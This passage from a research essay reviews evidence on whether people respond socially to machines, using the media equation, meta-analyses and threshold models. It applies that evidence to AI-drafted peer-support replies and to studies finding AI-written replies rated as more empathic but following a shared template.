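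The weakness of this version is that it can explain almost any result. If people are polite to a computer, they are using a script for people, and if they aren't, they are using one for machines. Perhaps Heyselaar's participants had learned that a questionnaire on a screen is just a form to fill in, but nobody had described that script before she ran the experiment. Gambino and colleagues accept that researchers first need to find out what the scripts are, and they recommend using open-ended questions and longer studies to do so. They also suggest, without testing it, that habits learned from machines could spread to human relationships, so that "we may treat people like computers."

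Lombard and Xu focus on what the machine is like. Their stronger, "primary" cues include a face, a human-sounding voice, eye gaze, gestures and a humanlike or animal-like shape, and any one of these should be enough to make people perceive a social entity. Language is not a primary cue, so their view fits the finding that people were not polite to a desktop computer that only displayed text, but it would not lead us to expect the Stanford students' politeness.

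Pepper had several primary cues, including a face and moving arms. When Pepper asked the questions instead of the tablet, the students felt more strongly that they were with someone (2.91 compared with 2.33 on a five-point scale), but they did not rate Pepper more kindly. People can apparently feel that a machine is socially present without treating it with ordinary politeness.

Lombard and Xu also think that a machine's ability to respond to its user should be enough to trigger social responses. This matters for language models, which often have no face or voice but, unlike the tutor of 1994, can answer whatever a person has just written. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives two reasons to expect CASA to hold for chatbots even if it fails for desktop computers: chatbots are still emerging, and their social cues are more advanced. If novelty produces the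 social response, it will fade as people get used to chatbots, but if the cues produce it, it should last.

This theory is also hard to refute. Its first proposition is that every media technology has at least some potential to evoke a social response. Lombard and Xu add that an experiment in which people treat machines differently from humans would not refute it, because people also treat children, strangers and friends differently. That may be a reasonable view of social behaviour, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people respond to machines as they respond to people.

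### Comparing machines with people directly

Most early CASA experiments had no human comparison group. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies that did have one. In these studies, adults interacted one to one with a machine or a person, and 146 of the studies had enough data to pool.

The machine and the person had to do the same job equally well. In one study, participants gave an improvised speech and received feedback from either a robot or a human evaluator. Both evaluators followed the same script, the human practised matching the robot's pace, and the researchers matched their heights. Only appearance, voice and what participants believed about their evaluator could differ.

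Zhou and colleagues express each result as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples:

g = J × (average with the machine − average with the person) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the variation within the two groups. J is slightly below 1 to correct for d's tendency to be too large in small samples. It is approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. It therefore reduces d by about 4% for two groups of ten and by less than 1% for a sample the size of Heyselaar's. A negative g means the machine got less of whatever the study measured. Zhou and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

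If people rated how much they liked their partner on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a g of −0.35 would mean that the machine scored about half a point lower than the human on average. A randomly chosen person with a machine partner would still give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person with a human partner about 40% of the time.

The separate effect sizes appear in the preprint, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. These are the most relevant ones:

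| Response | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
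| Perceived relational qualities | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.09 | 17 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

People treated machines less generously than humans, felt less moral obligation towards them and saw them as less capable of acting on their own intentions. But they told machines as much about themselves as they told humans, relied on them as much when uncertain and adapted to them as much, for instance by taking their advice. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people give machines the same instrumental value as humans but less intrinsic value.

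### Where machines fall short

Some of the shortfall may be reasonable. One measure of prosocial behaviour is the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. A person who keeps more when the other player is a machine may be selfish, or may realise that a machine has no use for money.

*One size fits all* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured consideration with a task in which a person takes one of several everyday items, such as two blue pens and a black one, before someone else picks. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the other person a choice of colour. Thirty-two people did the task before and after living with a small robot called Cozmo for three days. They came to see Cozmo as more humanlike but were no more considerate towards it. Because a robot doesn't need a pen, a second study used items that people had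 judged equally valuable to humans and robots. Participants in that study were more considerate overall than those in previous studies. Nientimp and colleagues warn that a measure designed for human relationships may not measure the same thing with a robot.

The likeability result also depends on the situation. Machines were much less likeable than people in games (−0.83) and service encounters (−0.59), but the difference was small and not significant in studies built around conversation (−0.13). It nearly vanished when the machine and the person looked alike (−0.06). *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) cites two further meta-analyses on customer service, in which customers reacted more negatively to automated agents, although less so than researchers had assumed. Peer support by text resembles the more favourable conditions, because it is conversation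 and the seeker sees no one.

### What equal behaviour means

To check whether the studies were too small to detect a difference, Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference in self-disclosure than if there was one. The ratio was 13 for behavioural trust and 19 for social alignment. This is good evidence that any average difference is small.

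Individual experiments can still differ from the pooled result. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes one in which 22 adults talked with two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They disclosed more to Sam. An experiment with 22 people should not outweigh the pooled result, but both chatbots followed the same script, so the introduction probably caused the difference.

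People may behave identically towards a machine and a person for different reasons. Someone who relies on a navigation system as much as on a friend with a map may just have found it accurate. *Who Accommodates Whom*, a paper on how people and AI adapt their language to each other, cites earlier work in which people copied a computer's sentence structure more than a human's. The researchers thought people did this because they expected the computer to understand less. If so, behaviour that looks like social closeness came from a low opinion of the machine. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence that some responses are equally strong, but not that they are equally social.

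### Imagined and live encounters

The category closest to peer support is perceived relational qualities. It covers how much rapport people felt, how responsive and empathic they found their partner, and how committed the partner seemed to meeting their needs. The average difference between machine and human partners was small and uncertain, but the results differed by type of study. In five studies, participants read a description of an encounter, imagined taking part, and rated the machine much lower than the person (−0.71, with an interval from −1.20 to −0.22). The 12 studies with real-time encounters found no significant difference (0.08, from −0.06 to 0.23).

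A likely reason is that people who imagine an encounter with a machine can judge it only by their beliefs about machines. They may believe that a machine can't care about anyone and give it a low rating for that reason. In a live encounter, they can also judge how the machine behaves, and it may be more attentive than they expected. Asking people whether they would feel understood by a machine is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

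However, this split comes from comparing different studies, not from randomly assigning people to imagine an encounter or take part in one, and the studies may have differed in other ways. For example, in three studies people rated how committed the partner was to serving a customer, and machines did especially badly (−0.87). The split might partly reflect what people were rating.

In eight of the 12 studies, the live machines also had help from a hidden person, who wholly or partly controlled them. These studies are good tests of what happens when people merely believe that a partner is a machine, but weaker evidence of how a machine of that period would have done by itself. Language models may now be able to hold such conversations without the hidden person.

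The evidence on empathy specifically is thin. Five studies gave an average of −0.22, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.21, so machines may seem considerably less empathic than people, or slightly more so.

### Experiments with language models

Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, but none that used generative AI met their criteria. They describe their results as a benchmark for the period before generative AI. Most of the studies also involved a single encounter. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) similarly notes that the original CASA experiments typically used one session with a rule-based computer, whereas current chatbots can remember users and adapt to them. This difference matters less for a seeker on Koko, who receives a few sentences from a stranger, than for someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening.

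Newer research suggests that machines can now write text that creates closeness, but that beliefs about the source still matter. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports that text from a language model created more closeness than text from humans, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. If people responded to machines exactly as they respond to people, the label should not have mattered.

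Treating a machine differently from a person can also be an advantage. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people who received support from AI were less afraid of being judged than those who received it from humans, and that this improved their well-being. They attribute the effect to people's expectation that AI has less capacity for experience than humans do. Someone who responded to the AI as they would to a person would presumably have feared judgment just as much. The early CASA experiments looked for benefits of treating computers socially, but this benefit seems to arise because people don't fully do so.

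Recorded conversations with ChatGPT also differ from those between people. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) analysed 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT and 10,784 between pairs of people, measuring how closely each message matched the previous one in vocabulary, style and emotion. Hedging and softening were associated with closer matching between people, but with less matching when ChatGPT used them. The paper also cites earlier research in which people became less polite as an interaction went on, and did so faster with AI than with other people.

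Part of this may be because the pairs of people were chatting as equals about topics they had been given reading material on, while ChatGPT's users mostly came with requests. Mitiaeva and Xiao reduced this problem by comparing the two speakers within each set of conversations, but could not remove it. Their ChatGPT conversations also include no models newer than the GPT-4.1 generation, so they can't show how people talk to the latest models.

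### The version that is still tenable

The literal media equation is no longer tenable. People consistently give machines less consideration and credit them with less agency than they give a human doing the same job, and the best direct test of politeness toward computers found none. Little evidence still supports the claim that everyone responds socially to even the simplest computer.

A narrower version of the media equation is still plausible: in a live exchange, people can open up to a machine that responds well, rely on it and feel rapport with it about as much as they would with a person, even while they believe it is a machine. Whether they do depends on the situation and on what they think the machine is. If this version is right, a seeker could feel understood by words from a language model, though not necessarily as strongly as by a human supporter. The evidence comes almost entirely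 from experiments in which people knew, or thought they knew, whether their partner was a machine or a person, whereas a seeker who reads an AI-drafted reply from a volunteer is dealing with both.

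## What the theory predicts when a person sends a machine's words

The early experiments involved one student and one computer, but an AI-drafted reply involves a seeker, a supporter and a model. We can't use the media equation to predict how people will respond to such a reply until we decide who the social actor is. The supporter sees the draft on a screen and chooses what to do with it, so the model is the obvious candidate in their case. The seeker could be responding to the supporter who sent the message, the model that wrote it or the bot that delivered it.

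### A machine between two people

In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy named this kind of exchange and defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve a communication goal. Talking to Siri doesn't count, because Siri doesn't represent another person. Koko's automatic replies of 2016 wouldn't count either, because the bot passed them off as its own and no volunteer sent them.

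Cases that do count differ in how much the AI changes and how much it can do without the sender's supervision. PeerPen's suggestions usually change less than a complete Koko draft, but in both systems the supporter decides what to send. Hancock and colleagues compare this arrangement to a principal delegating some authority to an agent.

Research on email and text messaging used to assume that a message expressed its sender's goals and that the reader knew this. With AI involved, the reader might see the machine as a filter on what the sender meant, as a separate social agent, or as something in between. Hancock and colleagues cite two contrasting findings. Readers still blamed writers, not the spellchecker, for spelling errors. But when people worked on a task together by text and it went badly, they held their partner less responsible if the partner had used "smart replies", the short ready-made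 answers some messaging apps suggest.

One possible reason for the difference is that a spellchecker corrects a person's words, while a smart reply supplies them. If so, a seeker would still see the supporter as the author of a lightly revised reply, but would give the supporter less credit and less blame for a reply that the AI drafted in full. This is a guess based on two studies that differ in many other ways.

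### Whom the reader responds to

Source orientation is whom or what a person takes to be the origin of a message. Solomon and Wash (2014) argue in *Human-What Interaction?* that a computer user can't engage with every possible source at once and has to settle on a few. A seeker reading a three-sentence reply is therefore unlikely to think about the supporter, the model, the company that trained it and Koko all at the same time.

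Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people using a computer respond to the computer itself or to a person behind it. In their first experiment, all participants had the same interaction, but some were told they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if people normally have the programmer in mind. Mentioning a hypothetical "networker" in a second experiment also made a difference, and Sundar and Nass concluded that people normally respond to the computer itself.

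Griffin's textbook account of Reeves and Nass describes what appears to be the first of these experiments. It reports that people who had heard about the programmers rated their computer tutor as less competent and less friendly. But the tutor called itself "I" in the programmer version and "this computer" in the other, and that difference in wording could have lowered the ratings. So could the strange idea of working with a programmer who wasn't there.

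Mentioning the hidden source in this experiment made the ratings worse, even though that source was human. So if seekers rate a reply lower after reading that AI helped write it, they may dislike AI, or they may dislike having their attention drawn to someone or something behind the message. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some seekers that another volunteer had helped write the reply.

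Reeves and Nass write that "people automatically assign responsibility for messages to those who deliver them". This is why newsreaders become famous and their editors don't. In peer support, the prediction depends on the platform. On a forum like Reddit, the reply appears under the supporter's handle, so the supporter should get the credit even if a model wrote every word. On Koko, Kokobot delivers every reply, including those that volunteers write alone, so the bot is a nearer source than the supporter. A note about AI might therefore do less harm on a forum than on Koko.

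### Why felt support might survive disclosure

The media equation suggests an argument that a seeker will still feel supported after learning that a machine helped:

1. Supportive wording, such as "that sounds exhausting", is a social cue.
2. Social cues set off social responses automatically.
3. Knowing that the cue came from a machine does not switch the response off.
4. So a reply that makes a seeker feel supported should still do so when the seeker knows that AI helped write it.

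The claim that supportive wording is a social cue is the easiest to accept. The flattery experiment suggests that kind words from a computer improve people's mood. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) cites an experiment by Moon that is closer to peer support, in which people revealed more intimate information to a computer that had first revealed something about itself.

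However, warm wording may become a less useful cue. Readers use the style of a message to judge the person who wrote it, and Hancock and colleagues suggest that they may learn less from style once they understand that AI can change it. A seeker who assumes that a model has drafted or edited every reply can't infer much about the sender from a gentle phrase. A truly mindless response wouldn't change at first, because a habit doesn't depend on whether the cue is still informative. But if people can learn new habits for dealing with machines, as Gambino and colleagues propose, the response could wear off later.

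The claim that the response is automatic is harder to defend. The best-known evidence for it was the politeness experiment, which failed to replicate and never measured whether a distressed person felt cared for. Langer's photocopier study also gives a reason for doubt, since people stopped accepting an empty reason once the favour became large enough to matter. A seeker who has just described a terrible week has a lot at stake and may read the reply very carefully. On the other hand, Reeves and Nass say that people find it hardest to override a social response when they are tired or preoccupied, and many seekers are both. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be stronger.

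The claim that knowledge leaves the response intact has some direct support. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video about sleep problems in which a virtual presenter appeared with an "AI-generated" label. Half saw a more humanlike version, which differed in the presenter's realism, gestures and wording and in the video's length. Those who saw it felt more strongly that someone was present. The humanlike version had no significant direct effect on trust in the information, but the results were consistent with an indirect effect through presence and the presenter's credibility. The experiment shows that people still reacted to humanlike cues with the label in view, but it can't show how much the label weakened the response, because nobody saw an unlabelled video.

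Reeves and Nass also allow an exception, writing that people accept media as real "absent a significant warning that we've been fooled". A label saying that AI wrote the message is arguably such a warning. The Stanford students had known for years that computers have no feelings, but nobody reminded them while they filled in the questionnaire. A label above a reply gives the seeker that reminder as they read. Defenders of the theory can therefore explain a large label effect by calling the label a significant warning, and a small one by saying that seekers barely noticed it. To make a testable prediction, they would have to say beforehand which labels count as significant warnings.

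Disclosure in peer support also changes what the seeker believes about another person, which it didn't do in the early experiments. Suppose someone receives a moving letter of condolence and then learns that the sender's secretary wrote it. They may well feel hurt, even though no machine is involved. If people apply the same rules to a message written by a model, they could feel let down by the supporter for the same reason. The media equation would then help explain the disappointment instead of predicting that there would be none.

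### Feeling supported and rating empathy

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is about how a seeker feels, while researchers measure perceived empathy by asking readers for a rating, which requires reflection. A seeker could find a reply comforting but, when asked how well the writer understood them, remember that a model wrote it and give a low score because they believe a model can't understand anyone. The theory of mindless responses doesn't cover that judgement, so a low score wouldn't refute the theory.

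This objection is partly right, but much of the evidence for the media equation also consists of ratings, including those in the politeness experiment. Defenders of the theory can't consistently accept ratings that show a social response and dismiss those that don't. The objection is stronger for questions about what the writer understood or felt than for questions about the reader's own mood, which readers can answer without deciding what a machine is capable of.

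Researchers could also observe what seekers do next, such as whether they write back and how much more they reveal, but behaviour doesn't always show a more social response than ratings do. Von der Pütten and colleagues report that in Aharoni and Fridlund's interview experiment, people smiled more and filled more silences when they thought the interviewer was human, but their evaluations of the interviewer didn't depend on what they believed. Only the ratings seemed to support the media equation. In a good study of disclosure, researchers would collect both measures and decide in advance which one tests the theory.

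### The threshold model

The main rival prediction comes from the threshold model of social influence, which Blascovich and colleagues published in 2002 to explain how people respond to characters in virtual reality. The model gives more weight to what people believe about the other party. It holds that whether a virtual character has a social effect depends on its agency, meaning how far people believe that a human controls it, and its behavioural realism, meaning how much it behaves like a human. Together these produce "social verification", the sense of having a meaningful exchange with someone, and people respond socially once this sense passes a threshold.

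If people know that a human controls the character, it passes the threshold even when it behaves crudely, but if they think it is only a program, it has to behave very realistically to pass. In text, behavioural realism probably corresponds most closely to how much a reply reads like one person's answer to the particular post.

The model therefore predicts that the effect of an AI label depends on the reply. A specific, well-judged reply might pass the threshold even if the seeker thinks a machine wrote it. A vague one, such as the TalkLife reply that tomorrow is a fresh start, might pass only if the seeker thinks a person wrote it, so the label would do real damage. The media equation predicts that the label would do little or no damage in either case.

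Von der Pütten and colleagues tested the two theories against each other. Participants talked about themselves to a virtual character, believing either that it was a computer program or that another person controlled it. In half of the conditions the character responded like an attentive listener, and in the other half it did nothing. Participants' beliefs about the character hardly affected how they evaluated it or how they behaved, while the listening behaviour affected both.

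This counts against the threshold model, since belief should have mattered at least when the character did nothing. It fits a revised version of Nass's theory better, in which any social cue produces some response and more humanlike cues produce a stronger one. Earlier studies that von der Pütten and colleagues describe were less consistent. In one, an audience inhibited people doing an unfamiliar task if they believed the audience was human, but not if they believed it was a program, as the threshold model would predict. In another, both belief and realism increased people's sense that someone was there, but the effect of one didn't depend on the other, contrary to the model.

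These studies led people to believe they were talking to either a human or a program. The threshold model has no rule for how much agency to assign to a volunteer who sends a machine's draft. If the seeker still thinks of the volunteer as the source, agency remains high and this model also predicts that the seeker will still feel supported. The two theories' predictions differ only if the label makes the seeker think of the machine as the source, so researchers comparing them have to ask seekers who they think was talking to them.

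### The supporter and the teammate

The supporter is in a position closer to that of the original participants because they deal with the machine directly. Nass, Fogg and Moon's teammate experiment is the most useful here because it measured whether people changed their own work to match a computer's. Each of the 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in the desert. They then exchanged views on every item with a computer and ranked the items again.

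A fixed rule generated the computer's ranking from the student's own. If the student put an item second, for example, the computer put it fifth. The computer's ranking therefore differed from every student's by the same amount, and it wasn't based on any expertise.

The researchers told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the rest that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently of this grouping, they told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that their evaluation would depend only on their own work.

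The team name had no significant effect on any measure, but students who expected to share an evaluation moved their final rankings significantly closer to the computer's. The difference was about 0.9 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 1.4), calculated from the test statistic that Nass and colleagues report and assuming groups of equal size. These students also thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, although everyone had read the same text.

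Nass and colleagues concluded that being on a team with a computer has the same effects as being on a team with a person, but they had no group with a human teammate. The conformity also has a less social explanation. Students who would get the same mark as the computer may have thought the pair would look better if they agreed. That would be a deliberate strategy, though a poor one given where the computer's ranking came from.

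A supporter who sends an AI draft is in a similar position, because the supporter and the model share the seeker's single rating of the message. Koko's note that a reply was "written in collaboration with Kokobot" is more like the team name, which had no effect by itself. The experiment therefore predicts that supporters will stay closer to a draft when the platform emphasises the shared rating, for example by showing them the ratings their replies with the tool have received. Nass and colleagues thought that changing the user's perception would be enough, without changing the interaction itself.

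The experiment most closely matches AI revision, where supporters write something of their own before they see the suggestions, just as the students made their own ranking first. Supporters who start with an AI draft have nothing of their own to compare it with, so they may well conform more, but the experiment didn't test this.

Reeves and Nass suggest that people may also conform because they can feel rude rejecting a character on a screen. Replacing an on-screen helper feels a little like dismissing someone, while changing the colour of a computer desktop does not. By this reasoning, supporters should discard fewer drafts from Kokobot, which spoke in the first person, than from PeerPen's plain "Generate" button. The prediction looks weaker now that the politeness effect has failed to replicate.

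### The supporter and the specialist

The "specialist" television experiment suggests that a label on a tool can change what people think of its output. Participants watched taped news stories and comedies. Half watched both on a set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The others watched the news on a set labelled "News Television" and the comedies on one labelled "Entertainment Television".

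Although the tapes were identical, viewers of the specialist sets found the news more interesting, important and informative, and the comedies more relaxing and somewhat funnier. Nass and Moon call this a premature cognitive commitment, meaning that people accept a label when they first meet it and don't reconsider it.

Dourish suspected that viewers were just using what they knew about American broadcasting. Reeves and Nass had also wondered whether viewers were thinking of specialist networks, and a further experiment supported this. In *Switching channels*, Leshner, Reeves and Nass (1998) likewise found that people rated identical news higher when they thought it came from a specialist channel. But Dourish's explanation doesn't easily account for why viewers also thought the specialist sets had a clearer picture and better colour, which knowledge of news channels would hardly lead them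 to expect. Their good impression of the programmes may have influenced how they judged everything else.

The theory predicts that supporters will think more highly of a draft from a "peer support specialist" than of the same draft from a general assistant. The television experiments measured opinions, so to predict that supporters will also send the draft more often, we have to assume that people are more likely to send what they think is good. By the same reasoning, Kokobot's introduction, "I'm just a robot," would have lowered supporters' opinions of its drafts. Koko's supporters still took a draft about half the time, but there was no different introduction for comparison, so we can't tell from that figure what effect this one had.

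Trusting a specialist can also be sensible. A model tuned on thousands of supportive exchanges may write better replies, and a supporter who knows this has a good reason to accept them. Researchers could distinguish sensible trust from mindless trust by putting the specialist label on some deliberately poor drafts. Supporters who judge the text should reject these drafts with or without the label, while supporters who follow the label should accept more of them when they carry it.

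### Predictions that evidence could refute

Testing a prediction of no difference requires a large study. Researchers need about 400 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They should also look at how widely the answers vary. *The User-In-Context Framework* emphasises that people respond to chatbots in very different ways. An average change of zero could therefore hide some seekers who feel betrayed and others who are relieved that no stranger had to struggle over a reply.

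| Person | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | Media equation: felt support survives an AI label | The same reply improves mood and prompts further disclosure about equally with and without the label | A clear drop with the label, even for good replies |
| Seeker | Threshold model: the label does more harm to replies that read less like a person's answer | A large drop for vague replies and a small one for specific replies | No drop, or the same drop for both |
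| Seeker | Source orientation: the nearest sender gets the credit | The label does less harm under a supporter's handle than when a bot delivers the reply | Equal harm in both cases |
| Supporter | Teammate effect: a shared rating increases conformity | Supporters change drafts less when the platform emphasises the shared rating | Equal editing whether or not it does |
| Supporter | Specialist effect: a label increases acceptance | Supporters accept more identical drafts, including poor ones, from a "specialist" | Equal acceptance, or more acceptance of good drafts only |

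## Why AI-written replies are rated as empathic, and the template they share

Readers who don't know who wrote a supportive reply tend to rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, by Ong and colleagues, pooled 19 effect sizes. According to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), all 19 favoured AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54. An effect of that size means a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

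The gap looks wider in medicine. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' replies to patients with those of health professionals, nearly all in writing. AI scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 studies, and the two exceptions were both about skin conditions. Across the 13 studies with usable figures, the average difference was 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

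The results behind that average range from −0.99 for questions to dermatologists to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints. They also depend on what the humans were trying to do. In the earliest study, by Ayers and colleagues, raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. Those physicians were answering strangers' medical questions on Reddit for free, and many may have been trying to inform rather than comfort.

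Comparing AI with people trained to comfort others is more useful for peer support. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, recruited five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The volunteers and GPT-4 each replied to ten short first-person accounts, half of good experiences and half of bad ones. Readers saw one human reply and one AI reply to each account. They rated how compassionate and how impersonal each reply was and how well it reflected the person's emotional state, and chose the better one.

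The 126 readers who didn't know which replies were written by AI rated those replies 0.83 points higher on the five-point compassion scale and chose them 74% of the time. AI kept a smaller lead among readers who saw labels. Its lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

In an earlier experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked ten ordinary people, rather than crisis volunteers, to write replies, and kept those of the five whom colleagues ranked as most compassionate. Readers still rated the AI replies as more compassionate, with a d of 0.73. They rated the crisis volunteers' replies as no more compassionate than those of these five people.

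The experiment had hundreds of readers but only five crisis volunteers, so it measures opinions of those five people's replies precisely and is much weaker evidence about crisis volunteers in general. The volunteers also normally work by telephone, where their tone of voice helps comfort callers.

### Outside readers and the person in distress

The raters in these studies were almost never the people who needed support. Those in Howcroft and colleagues' review included clinicians, students, members of the public and patients standing in for the person who had asked. Howcroft and colleagues point out that clinicians and patients can rate the same care differently.

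Only the seeker can check a paraphrase against what they meant, because outside readers have just the post. A stranger may find "It sounds like you're hurt" perceptive when the seeker is actually furious. Advice that seems sensible to a reader may be something the seeker has already tried. Outside readers also often see two replies side by side, which makes a short or awkward one look worse than it would alone.

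The AI advantage could be larger or smaller for seekers than for a panel of strangers. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, suggest that recipients judge replies generously and may feel heard as soon as they detect an intention to comfort. If so, seekers would rate a clumsy human reply higher than the panel would.

Some studies put raters closer to the seeker's position. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) assigned 431 people a scenario of verbal harassment and had them rate replies to it. GPT-4o's replies averaged 4.95 for taking the person's perspective, compared with 4.23 for mental health professionals and 4.11 for people without training. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, the people who received the replies also found AI's more supportive when they didn't know the source. So the advantage probably isn't just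 due to using outside readers. But rating a reply to an assigned scenario is still very different from waiting for one while in distress.

### Ten supportive moves

Readers like these replies, but their ratings don't identify what the replies contain. Gueorguieva and colleagues therefore defined ten "tactics" that a coder can find in the text without guessing what the writer felt. The table assigns letters to the seven tactics that appear in the template.

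| Move | Letter | Example |
|---|:---:|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would feel that way." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "It sounds like you and your sister have stopped talking." |
| Empowerment | E | "You've got this." |
| Reappraisal | R | "This won't last forever." |
| Advice | A | "You could write to her." |
| Information | I | "Poor sleep makes people irritable." |
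| Self-disclosure | – | "That happened to me too." |
| Questioning | – | "What did she say?" |
| Assistance | – | "Message me any time." |

In their first study, the researchers used 101 Reddit posts about subjects such as relationships, work and mental health. They hired 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field, told them to write as a close friend would, and collected 290 replies. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 each answered all 101 posts. The researchers prompted the models to reply as peer supporters in 100 to 150 words.

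Five hundred readers who didn't know the source rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale. The human replies averaged 3.71, and each model's replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. This gap is smaller than the one with the crisis volunteers, perhaps because the human writers here had no length limit and were paid $18 to $30 an hour.

Longer replies can't explain why readers preferred the models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, because the human replies averaged 234 words, compared with 147 for Llama and 166 for Qwen. Length may help AI elsewhere. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT's full-length replies beat those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not do so significantly.

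Humans and models both used about five or six different kinds of move per reply, but the models kept using the same few. All three models paraphrased in at least 97% of their replies, and validated and gave advice in roughly 90% or more. They asked a question in at most 11% of replies. They never disclosed an experience of their own, while the human writers did so in 17% of replies.

### The template as a pattern of letters

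Coders marked where each move occurred, which turned every reply into a string of letters. Gueorguieva and colleagues then looked for a pattern that would fit as many strings as possible and cover as much of each one as possible. They wrote it as a regular expression, a notation programmers use to search text:

`^ X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these", a plus sign means "one or more times", and a question mark means "once or not at all". For example, `[PV]+` matches P, V, PV or PVPV, and `X?` makes an opening "I'm so sorry" optional. Consecutive repeats of a move count once, so three pieces of advice in a row are coded as a single A.

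Suppose a seeker writes that her employer has cut her hours, that she lies awake worrying about the rent and that she has snapped at her brother. An invented reply might go like this:

| Phrase | Letter | Part of the pattern |
|---|:---:|---|
| "I'm so sorry." | X | `X?` |
| "It sounds like the rent is keeping you up every night." | P | `[PV]+` |
| "Anyone would be on edge." | V | `[PV]+` |
| "You could ask your landlord for an extra week," | A | `[AIP]+` |
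| "since many would rather wait than lose a tenant." | I | `[AIP]+` |
| "This month will pass," | R | `[VXER]+` |
| "and you're stronger than you feel right now." | E | `[VXER]+` |
| "Maybe send your brother a message tomorrow." | A | `[AIP]+` |

The string is XPVAIREA. The reply skips the optional `[XE]?` and ends before the last two groups. It still counts as a fit because Gueorguieva and colleagues also accepted replies that ended at certain earlier points in the pattern. The template covers all eight moves in the reply.

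If the reply also includes "I went through this last winter" after the sentence about the rent, it no longer fits the pattern at all. Every other phrase is the same, but the pattern has no place for self-disclosure.

The template is quite loose after its opening. The groups `[AIP]` and `[VXER]` alternate and together contain all seven lettered moves. Once a reply has paraphrased or validated and moved on to advice, information or more paraphrasing, it can use those seven moves in any order and still fit. The pattern mainly describes how a reply begins and the absence of three moves: sharing an experience, asking a question and offering help.

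In the first study, 61% of the human replies fitted the opening of the template, but only 40% fitted all of it. A reply that fits the opening can fail the full template only by using one of the three moves the template leaves out: sharing something, asking something or offering something. So among replies that fitted the opening, about a third of the human ones went on to use at least one of these moves, compared with between 1% and 8% of the models'.

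Disclosing an experience, asking a question and offering help all make more sense from a person. Someone who discloses an experience should have lived it, and someone who asks a question or offers help should be around later. A supporter who edits an AI draft could add all three, and shared experience in particular may help make a reply seem genuine.

### How many replies fit

The second study used 1,000 Reddit posts and later versions of the same models. The human replies were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words. The first of the two percentages below is the share of replies that fitted the template, and the second is how much of a fitting reply the template covered.

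| Writer | Replies that fit | Share of a fitting reply covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First study** | | |
| People with psychology degrees | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| **Second study** | | |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 60% | 81% |

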